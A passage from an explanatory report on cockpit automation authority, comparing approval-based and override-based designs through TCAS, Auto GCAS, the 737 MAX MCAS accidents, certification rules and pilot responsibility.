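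Automating a manoeuvre can improve the usual result but make a particular kind of encounter worse. In Pritchett and Fleming's (2013) *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, pilots complied on average for 96.6 percent of the time an advisory lasted, but complied from start to finish in only 68 percent of runs. An automatic response raised the share of runs with full compliance, but it greatly reduced the percentage of time in compliance in crossing climbs, where the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

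The case for the autopilot is also weaker evidence against management by consent than it seems, because researchers have compared the autopilot with flying by hand. Under management by consent, a pilot could press one button to let the autopilot fly the advisory. This would remove the delicate manual correction and so prevent many of the weak and excessive responses. It would not help when pilots don't react at all, as happened with about a quarter of climb and descend advisories.

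### Avoiding the ground in a fighter

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground while their aircraft is working normally, because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force F-16s had 34 such accidents, which killed 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls the aircraft up without waiting for the pilot's approval.

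The system uses satellite navigation to locate the aircraft and compares its projected path with a digital terrain map. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, says that it begins the recovery "at the last instant". It rolls the aircraft upright if necessary and pulls up. Asia Times adds that it returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it, so this is management by exception, although the pilot has only a few seconds to object.

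The late start matters because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. If a system had to ask first, it would have to ask earlier:

height at which to ask = height lost in the recovery + safety margin + (rate of descent × time to approve)

If an automatic system needs the pilot's approval to pull out of a dive, it must either warn the pilot earlier or start the recovery later. In an invented example, a fighter dives at 600 feet per second, loses 2,500 feet while pulling up and needs a margin of 300 feet. A system that acts on its own can start the recovery at 2,800 feet above the ground. If the pilot needs three seconds to approve, the system has to ask at 4,600 feet. A pilot who always planned to pull up at 4,000 feet would never trigger the first system, but would receive a needless request from the second on every dive. Pilots who receive many needless requests will probably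 stop taking them seriously.

On 5 May 2016, the pilot of an allied country's F-16 lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and saved him. Because he was unconscious, he could not have answered a request for approval, however early it came.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of crashes of this kind. The saves are stronger evidence than the estimate, though some of them depend on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That judgement is less certain for a distracted pilot than for an unconscious one.

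A fair assessment also needs the number of unwanted recoveries, because a sudden pull-up could ruin an attack or send the aircraft towards another in its formation. Air Combat Command, which is in charge of the Air Force's fighters, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure. The tests show that the recovery worked once it started, but they don't measure how often the system would start one in service that the pilot didn't need.

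### Conditions for choosing a mode

In these two systems, the aircraft acts without asking the pilot, even though few functions are more critical than avoiding a collision. This seems to contradict a common rule, which McDaniel argues for in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, that higher levels of automation suit functions that are very reliable and not very critical. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey agreed that higher levels suit less important tasks.

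The contradiction arises because a critical task can make two different errors costly. The aircraft may carry out a harmful action, or it may fail to carry out a necessary one in time. Management by consent guards against the harmful action, while management by exception guards against the delay. Ignoring the possibility that a pilot wrongly overrides a necessary action, the automation should act without asking if

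(chance that the action is needed × share of approvals that would come too late × harm from acting too late)

is greater than

(chance that the action is wrong × extra share of wrong actions that would get through without approval × harm from a wrong action).

The table applies this to a TCAS level-off advisory and a new route in cruise. All the numbers are invented, and the harm values matter only relative to each other.

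| | Collision advisory | New route in cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is needed | 1% | 99% |
| Approvals that would come too late | 40% | 5% |
| Harm from acting too late | 100,000 | 1 |
| Expected harm from asking | 400 | About 0.05 |
| Chance that the action is wrong | 99% | 1% |
| Extra wrong actions that would get through | 50% | 30% |
| Harm from a wrong action | 1 | 10,000 |
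| Expected harm from not asking | About 0.5 | 30 |
| Better choice | Act | Ask |

Reliability alone can't determine whether the automation should act or ask. In this example, the aircraft should act on the collision advisory even though it is unnecessary 99 times out of 100, because a needless level-off uses little time and fuel. The aircraft should ask before following the route, which is right 99 times out of 100, because a wrong route could lead into a mountain.

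The assumption that most collision advisories are unnecessary is realistic, although the exact proportion assumed may not be. Drozdowski and Michalski found that 66 percent of the advisories they counted were level-off advisories. They explain that TCAS often gives one when two aircraft are approaching altitudes 1,000 feet apart, as their controllers intended. TCAS has no information about the crews' plans to level off, so it treats a fast climb or descent as a collision course.

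A wrong action does less harm if the pilot can reverse it. If the automation pulls a fighter up needlessly, the pilot gets control back within seconds and can usually continue the flight, so a very short override window is acceptable. It would be far less acceptable for an action the pilot might not be able to undo, such as shutting down an engine that may not restart.

The time available affects how many approvals come too late, but it doesn't alone determine whether the automation should ask or act. When time is short and a wrong action would be disastrous, neither management by consent nor management by exception offers much protection. The designer then has to make the automation more reliable or limit what it can do.

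The least certain number in the calculation is the extra share of wrong actions that would get through if the automation acted without approval. If pilots approve wrong routes almost as often as they would fail to override them, asking for approval has little benefit. None of the experiments described earlier provides this number for airline crews.

Designers can also combine the modes, as in the countdowns before the Airbus emergency descent and autoland. A countdown works well when there is time to ask but silence probably means the pilot is in trouble. In ordinary flight, silence more often means the crew is busy, so it is a poor reason to change the route.

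Designers can also reduce how often the decision arises. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace, and SESAR found that changing how the autopilot levels off was very effective at preventing unnecessary advisories without making TCAS less safe. Fewer unnecessary advisories would also give pilots less reason to ignore the necessary ones.

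### Helping pilots judge a proposal

A display can help pilots give informed consent by showing the side effects of an approval. For example, a runway change can delete the altitude limits for a descent. The FMC could list the deleted limits next to the new runway and highlight them before the pilot presses EXEC, so that the pilot could find the deletion without first suspecting it.

Olson recommends that automation show why it is acting as well as what it is doing. "Descend now" is hard to judge, but "descend now to cross the next waypoint at 10,000 feet" gives the pilot a limit to compare with the clearance. He also recommends colour changes or sounds for important information, and graphics instead of numbers when a pilot has to combine several values. A side view of the planned descent would show a missing altitude limit as a change in the path.

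Each of these measures takes some of the pilot's attention. If every proposal comes with a list of ten changes, the pilot may read none of them. A designer might highlight only changes that the pilot didn't request, since pilots are worst at noticing those, but then the computer has to identify what the pilot intended. Olson describes an experimental system, the agenda manager, that was only partly successful at inferring pilots' goals from their words and actions and comparing them with what the automation was doing.

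Olson suggests that procedures should also draw on controllers and dispatchers, because the second pilot tends to miss the same errors as the first. The check in the cockpit might be more independent if the second pilot read the clearance and said what the aircraft should do before looking at the proposed route. If the pilot says "cross at 10,000 feet" and the display shows no limit, the difference is easier to notice. This check is a reasonable idea, but it has not been tested.

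### Making an override usable

*Innovative Flight Deck Function Allocation Concepts for NextGen* (Letsu-Dake, Rogers and colleagues, 2012) compares two flight deck designs for future airliners under NextGen, the American programme to modernise air traffic control. In one, "pilot as pilot", the crew stays closely involved in flying, delegates tasks to the automation and can take any of them back at any time. In the other, "pilot as manager", the automation does most of the flying, but the pilots and the automation can override each other.

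Letsu-Dake and colleagues want the manager's cockpit to have a simple, quick, error-tolerant manual mode for emergencies and clear rules for each transfer of authority between pilot and automation. They see the sharing of authority as perhaps the largest problem with this design, since a simple, workable set of rules may not exist. If a pilot and the automation can each override the other, a pilot in an emergency may not know whose decision will stand. The "pilot as pilot" design avoids this problem because the pilot always has final authority, but it may give the crew too much work.

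Both designs are Honeywell concepts that have not been tested with crews, but they suggest that an override needs to do more than switch the automation off. Most override complaints in Olson and Sarter's survey concerned reprogramming, so a useful cockpit might have one control that stops the latest automatic change and restores the previous state while the autopilot keeps flying. This control would need protection against accidental use, because some pilots already find overrides too easy to trigger.

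### Training

Pritchett and Fleming found that altering the traffic display had no significant effect on how well pilots followed TCAS advisories, but a training programme was effective. EUROCONTROL recommends regular simulator sessions with realistic scenarios that crews don't know about beforehand. If pilots expected the advisory, they wouldn't have to overcome surprise.

Simulator time is scarce and expensive. Olson proposes desktop trainers that reproduce the main cockpit controls and lead pilots through cases in which the automation does something they did not intend. Pilots could practise the parallel runway change, for instance, until they learned to check the altitude limits. Such training works only for problems already discovered, and pilots can forget it, so it is better used to supplement clear displays than to replace them.

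### What regulators require

Certification rules for large airliners focus on whether pilots can understand the automation and intervene, rather than prescribing consent or exception for every function. The American rule on equipment used by flight crews, 14 CFR 25.1302, requires the equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and to let the crew intervene in a way appropriate to the task. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a corresponding rule, CS 25.1302.

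The American autopilot rule, 14 CFR 25.1329, is more specific. Each pilot must have a control for disconnecting the autopilot quickly. The display must show the current mode, any armed modes and any automatic changes between modes. The autopilot must not create a hazard when a pilot overrides it by applying force to the controls, a sensible requirement in light of Nagoya. EASA's CS 25.1329 covers the same subjects. These rules concern the autopilot, so they don't prohibit hard limits in the flight controls.

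EASA has gone further on machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from data instead of following only rules that programmers wrote. Its 2024 guidance sorts such systems into three levels. A Level 1 system assists a human, a Level 2 system can also decide and act under human direction or supervision, and a Level 3 system acts with much less supervision or none. The guidance covers the first two levels, for which EASA asks developers to provide explanations that suit the user's task. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy artificial intelligence and opened them for comment until February 2026. They won't bind manufacturers unless EASA adopts them.

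European researchers are also studying how pilots could supervise such systems. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* describes the HAIKU project, whose test cases include an assistant for a single pilot in an emergency and one for a crew that has to divert to another airport. Future assistants may carry out their own tasks, negotiate with the crew and reconsider their goals. The project therefore looks for small shifts in the human's role that could leave a pilot unable to detect a mistake and step in. For example, a pilot who approves only the assistant's goal may have no say if the assistant later changes it.

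Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, with current cockpit designs, this could not be shown to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The unsolved problems included fatigue, a pilot falling ill and the loss of cross-checking. A pilot alone at the controls has no colleague to check the automation's proposals under management by consent, or to help notice its actions under management by exception.

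## When does a right to approve or override give a pilot real power to prevent harm?

A pilot left alone at the controls during cruise has the same right as a crew of two to refuse a proposal or stop an automatic action, but is less likely to use it in time. This formal right comes from the rules and the design of the controls. Preventive ability is the pilot's chance of noticing a harmful action, understanding it and stopping it in time. That chance can fall close to zero even though the formal right does not change.

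### Calculating preventive ability

The pilot has to succeed at three steps in order, so the chance of preventing harm is a product:

preventive ability = P(notices) × P(understands, if the pilot has noticed) × P(acts effectively in time, if the pilot has understood)

P stands for probability. "Understands" means knowing enough to choose a remedy that works, which may be less than a full diagnosis.

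To prevent harm, a pilot must notice a problem, understand it, and act on it, so one weak step limits the chance of success. If the pilot has a 90 percent chance of completing each step, the chance of preventing harm is about 73 percent. If the chance of noticing drops to 10 percent and the others stay the same, the chance of preventing harm falls to about 8 percent, and even a perfect override switch would raise it only to 9 percent. The formal right to approve or override matters only at the last step. Pilots need it to act, but they may still fail to notice or understand the problem.

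Suppose a data link clearance routes the aircraft too close to high ground. All the numbers in this example and in the table are invented. Under management by consent, 60 percent of crews notice something wrong on the map, 90 percent of those understand the danger, and 95 percent of those refuse the route before anyone presses EXEC. Under management by exception, the aircraft starts the turn by itself. Fewer crews notice, because they have no approval to give, and some of those who understand the problem run out of time. The table also includes a case in which a crew short of oxygen needs an emergency descent.

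| Case | Notices | Understands | Acts in time | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong route, management by consent | 60% | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| Wrong route, management by exception | 40% | 90% | 80% | 29% |
| Needed descent, management by consent | 80% | 60% | 75% | 36% |
| Needed descent, management by exception | Not required | Not required | Not required | 97% |

Consent is safer than exception for the wrong route but less safe for the descent. In the last row, the aircraft descends unless the crew wrongly cancels the descent, as it does 3 percent of the time in this example. The crew's ability to prevent harm hardly matters there, because the automation prevents it.

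The 51 percent for consent doesn't count wrong routes that crews approve and then override once the aircraft turns. If crews caught 29 percent of the remaining wrong routes at that point, the total would rise to about 65 percent. But a crew that has just approved a turn expects it and has little reason to question it. If crews caught only 10 percent, the total would be about 56 percent.

No experiment described so far measured all three steps with the same crews. Olson and Sarter's work on consent is mainly about noticing, while certification tests cover acting in time after a failure the test pilot knows about. Multiplying results from these different studies would give a precise number with little meaning. The formula is more useful for finding the weakest step in a particular system.

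### Why a second pilot may add little

If each of two pilots misses 30 percent of wrong routes, both will miss 9 percent of them (30 percent of 30 percent) only if their misses are independent. Two pilots who look at the same display often miss the same things, so the share that both miss is probably higher.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the display gives no sign of the error in 20 percent of cases, so both pilots miss it. In the other 80 percent, each pilot independently misses 12.5 percent. Each pilot's overall miss rate is still 30 percent:

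0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30

But the chance that both miss the error is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21

The crew misses about 21 percent of the wrong routes, more than twice the 9 percent given by multiplying the pilots' individual miss rates. Adding a third pilot who looks at the same display could not bring the figure below 20 percent.

The pilots' errors may coincide because they share a display, have the same gaps in their training, or are both tired at the end of a night flight.

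The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which advises manufacturers on safety assessments, treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of possible common causes include a sensor that supplies several systems and an error by the flight crew. By the same standard, two pilots who rely on one misleading display should not count as two safeguards. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify crew errors, so a designer has to argue from the cockpit's features and the crew's tasks that the two pilots' checks are independent.

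### What the 737 MAX software did

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX 8, crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. In both aircraft, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added MCAS to counter this. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer to lower the nose.

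Boeing fitted two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but a high reading from either could activate MCAS. If the pilots moved the stabilizer back and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved it again five seconds later. This was management by exception, because MCAS acted without approval and the pilots could stop it.

Pilots had two main ways to counter MCAS. Switches on each control wheel could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement, but only until MCAS started again. Two cutout switches between the pilots blocked all commands to the stabilizer's electric motor, after which a pilot had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column had also stopped the motor from pushing the nose down, but Boeing bypassed that protection for MCAS. As at Nagoya, a natural reaction on the controls did not have the effect pilots might have expected.

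### What the crews knew

Before the Lion Air accident, the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. Indonesia's final accident report, published in October 2019, lists the missing guidance among the factors that contributed to the crash. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements about the system. Manuals and training materials for American airlines therefore omitted it. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

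Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots what a false angle-of-attack reading could do. It instructed them to use the existing runaway stabilizer procedure, set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew flew after this directive, so they did not start with the same knowledge as the Lion Air crew.

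### Three flights with the same fault

The day before the accident, another Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same error, a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. After MCAS had pushed the nose down several times, the captain noticed the stabilizer moving and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once. He turned it off again, and the crew flew to their destination using the hand wheel to move the stabilizer.

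That crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help them observe, and several minutes to see a pattern. Their success shows that a crew could control the aircraft without knowing about MCAS, but not that most crews would.

On the accident flight the next day, the crew countered the nose-down movements with the switches on the control wheels. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, and then retracted them. MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in the next six minutes, and the pilots did not fully reverse the last few movements. They never used the cutout switches. The earlier captain had reported some of the alerts to an engineer after landing. But according to the Indonesian report, he had not recorded the stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer procedure in the aircraft's log, so the next crew did not learn how the previous one had kept control.

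The first officer also asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude, and later for its speed. Controllers normally receive an aircraft's altitude from its own transponder, so the altitude they report can contain the same error as the aircraft's instruments and is not an independent check.

The Ethiopian crew identified the correct switches. The left sensor suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly reversed the movement. When MCAS acted again, he reversed the new movement but not what remained of the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped the motor but left the stabilizer too far nose-down, and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief nose-up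 commands from the pilots, which suggests the motor was back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and the nose dropped.

The crews failed at different steps. All three noticed that something was wrong, because their controls were shaking and their instruments disagreed. The Lion Air accident crew did not make the diagnosis that would have led them to use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew seem to have made it, but the stabilizer was still in a dangerous position after the automation had stopped moving it, as it was for the captain at Nagoya.

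### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure or exceptional skill. It also assumed that they would re-trim the aircraft immediately and, if the fault continued, recognise it as a runaway stabilizer and follow the memorised procedure. Boeing therefore classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", so the rest of the design had to meet less demanding requirements.

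Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots felt heavier controls and saw the nose drop and the trim wheel turn. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no warnings about conflicting speeds and altitudes. On the real flights, one bad sensor both activated MCAS and set off these alarms, which made MCAS's actions harder to understand.

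According to the US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, early in the aircraft's development a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic. One case doesn't establish an average response time, but it shows that even a test pilot, who had good reason to expect trouble, can respond slowly.

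GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) summarises a review by aviation authorities from several countries. The reviewers found that manufacturers seemed to use the official response times for test pilots, up to four seconds in total, to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it. The reviewers found no studies that supported the official times. FAA studies of private pilots had recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer times even for events they expected.

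### What the NTSB recommended

In September 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, which fall into three groups:

- **Existing designs:** make Boeing reassess the MAX with all the alerts that a fault could produce, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. Require the same of other American-certified airliners, and alert foreign regulators to the problem.
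- **Assumptions about pilots:** develop reliable ways to test how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and then make those methods part of certification.
- **Alerts:** set design standards for systems that help pilots find the most urgent problem, and then require manufacturers to install them.

These recommendations concern the first two steps of preventive ability more than the third. The MAX already had an effective switch for stopping the motor, and the NTSB wanted crews to be more likely to know when to use it. The NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports. Robert Sumwalt, then its chairman, said in an NTSB statement that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

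Boeing changed MCAS before the MAX returned to service. The revised version compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and cannot move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the control column. These changes protect the aircraft even if a crew is slow to understand what is happening.

### Changes to the rules since the accidents

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. If an automated system acts without a command and controls a function critical to flight, the Act requires the manufacturer to tell the FAA how the system works and how it can fail, as the agency's *Notice 8110.119* sets out. This gives regulators information they partly lacked about MCAS, but it doesn't by itself add anything to a pilot's manual.

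The Act also requires manufacturers to use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, they must base these assumptions on test data or another technical method and take account of the scientific consensus on human factors. The requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues certain regulations following an expert review, a condition that was still in the code as published in April 2026. Congress didn't set a response time in seconds, which allows different assumptions for sudden and slow failures.

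Since December 2022, a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code has prohibited the FAA from certifying a new airliner type without an alerting system that helps crews prioritise. The ban exempts applications that manufacturers submitted before the Act. Congress later added a separate deadline for the MAX. Starting three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10, nobody may operate a MAX without approved safety enhancements, including a calculated angle of attack to compare with the sensor readings and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

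The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a final rule from 2024, standardised the criteria that manufacturers use to assess failures across an aircraft's systems. In its accompanying advice, the FAA recommends something close to an override window, with warnings that come while the aircraft and its crew can still prevent a catastrophe. The FAA also advises manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and not to rely on pilots in place of sound design. Boeing's assessment of MCAS would have been more thorough if it had simulated a late response together with all the alarms.

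Work on the methods has moved more slowly. REDAC (2024), a committee that advises the FAA on research, was still urging the agency to begin a potentially years-long project on advanced alerting systems. GAMA proposed in 2023 that the industry develop its own methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and in December 2025 it published *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests*. Choosing representative pilots is important because a test pilot may notice and diagnose a fault that would confuse a newly qualified first officer. But GAMA's guidance is not binding, and it represents manufacturers, whose costs rise if tests show that pilots need more time.

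### Responsibility without control

Billings started from the principle that the pilot in command has responsibility for the flight and authority over it. This principle appears in American law as 14 CFR 91.3, which also lets the pilot break other flight rules as far as necessary in an emergency that requires immediate action. International rules are similar and hold the pilot in command responsible whether or not that pilot is handling the controls. A captain is therefore still responsible for a turn made by the autopilot.

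The rule exists so that somebody can decide in an emergency without first settling who caused the problem. It also gives captains a reason to check the automation and to refuse a flight they consider unsafe. Neither purpose requires the captain to have had much control over the automation's design.

Holding people responsible is harder to justify when it is used to assign blame afterwards. In *Behind Human Error* (2010), David Woods, Sidney Dekker and colleagues describe a double bind in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the steps they think necessary. A pilot can face a similar mismatch even with full legal authority. The Lion Air captain had the authority to switch off the stabilizer motor, but his manuals did not mention the function that was moving it.

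Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can take the blame for a failure despite having had only limited control over an automated system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, whose crew had to take over suddenly when the automation disconnected. She worries that attention to the pilots' last actions can hide the earlier decisions about design and training that made those actions more likely, though she doesn't claim that the pilots made no mistakes.

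The MAX accidents support part of this argument. Some early comments from industry and in the press focused on what the crews should have done. Official investigators later criticised Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight, and Boeing made its admission to the Department of Justice. The misplaced blame Elish describes can follow an accident, but a thorough public investigation can correct it, though most incidents never receive one on that scale.

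Blaming the design can also go too far. In December 2022, when Ethiopia published its final report on the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the NTSB objected to the conclusion that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. It argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. The pilots had left the engines at take-off thrust, and the rising speed probably made the manual trim wheel harder to turn. The Ethiopian investigators gave much more weight to the design. Both could be partly right, since a crew can have a real chance to prevent an accident and still face a task that many competent crews would fail.

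The three steps are a fairer way to divide responsibility than asking only whether the pilot had a switch. Designers decide how visible an automatic action is. Manufacturers, regulators and airlines decide what pilots learn about it, and the pilots decide whether to study and check. The Lion Air crew could not have studied a function that their manuals left out, but the crew at Cali could have had the second pilot confirm the waypoint, as their airline required. The Cali crew had more power to prevent their error, so they bear more responsibility for it, even though a confusing database helped cause it.

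### How often pilots prevent harm

Accident reports understate pilots' ability to prevent harm because they leave out the flights on which pilots succeeded. To find this missing evidence, a joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry combined accident and incident reports with notes by trained observers who had sat in the cockpit on ordinary airline flights. Its members included Sarter and Woods, whose research had exposed many weaknesses in cockpit automation, and people from Airbus, Boeing and a pilots' union. The first finding from operating experience in the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is that pilots mitigate risk.

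According to the group's data, pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA applied this share to the roughly 244 million airline flights worldwide between 2007 and 2016, and estimated that pilots managed a malfunction on nearly 49 million of them. There were 388 accidents over the same period, and they assumed that human error contributed to 80 percent, or about 310. By these estimates, pilots managed a malfunction roughly 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

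The ratio overstates what pilots prevented, because most malfunctions would not have caused an accident. Many affect equipment with a working backup. Nobody knows what share would have led to an accident without the pilots, but if it were, for example, one in 1,000, the ratio would fall to about 157 to one, which is still impressive. The calculation also covers malfunctions of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often pilots catch an autopilot that is working normally but doing the wrong thing.

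Successful interventions are hard to count because a flight that lands safely usually produces no investigation. In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk for the Society of Experimental Test Pilots, a speaker complains that safety reporting systems always focus on pilot error. The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew kept control of the same aircraft, and a fuller record of what they had done might have stopped it from flying again or shown the next crew which switches to use.

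The available evidence still shows that a pilot's right to override is not mostly symbolic. Pilots routinely deal with faults, and the FAA notes that crews also detect and correct many of their own errors during normal flights. They do best when they recognise the problem and have practised the response. In *Solving the brittleness problem*, Mohrmann (2026) argues that crews cope much less well when the aircraft's behaviour is opaque and no procedure fits. He suggests that long experience with reliable systems and strict procedures gradually makes crews less adaptable. This explanation is a proposal in a preprint, but it fits the MAX flights, whose crews had a suitable procedure but struggled to see that it applied.

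Pilots therefore have a duty to stay able to prevent harm by checking proposals, learning how the automation behaves and keeping up their flying skills. American airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days, but they can do so without ever diagnosing an unexpected movement of the stabilizer. Practice in diagnosing such problems depends on the airline providing simulator time and on the manufacturer disclosing what the automation can do.
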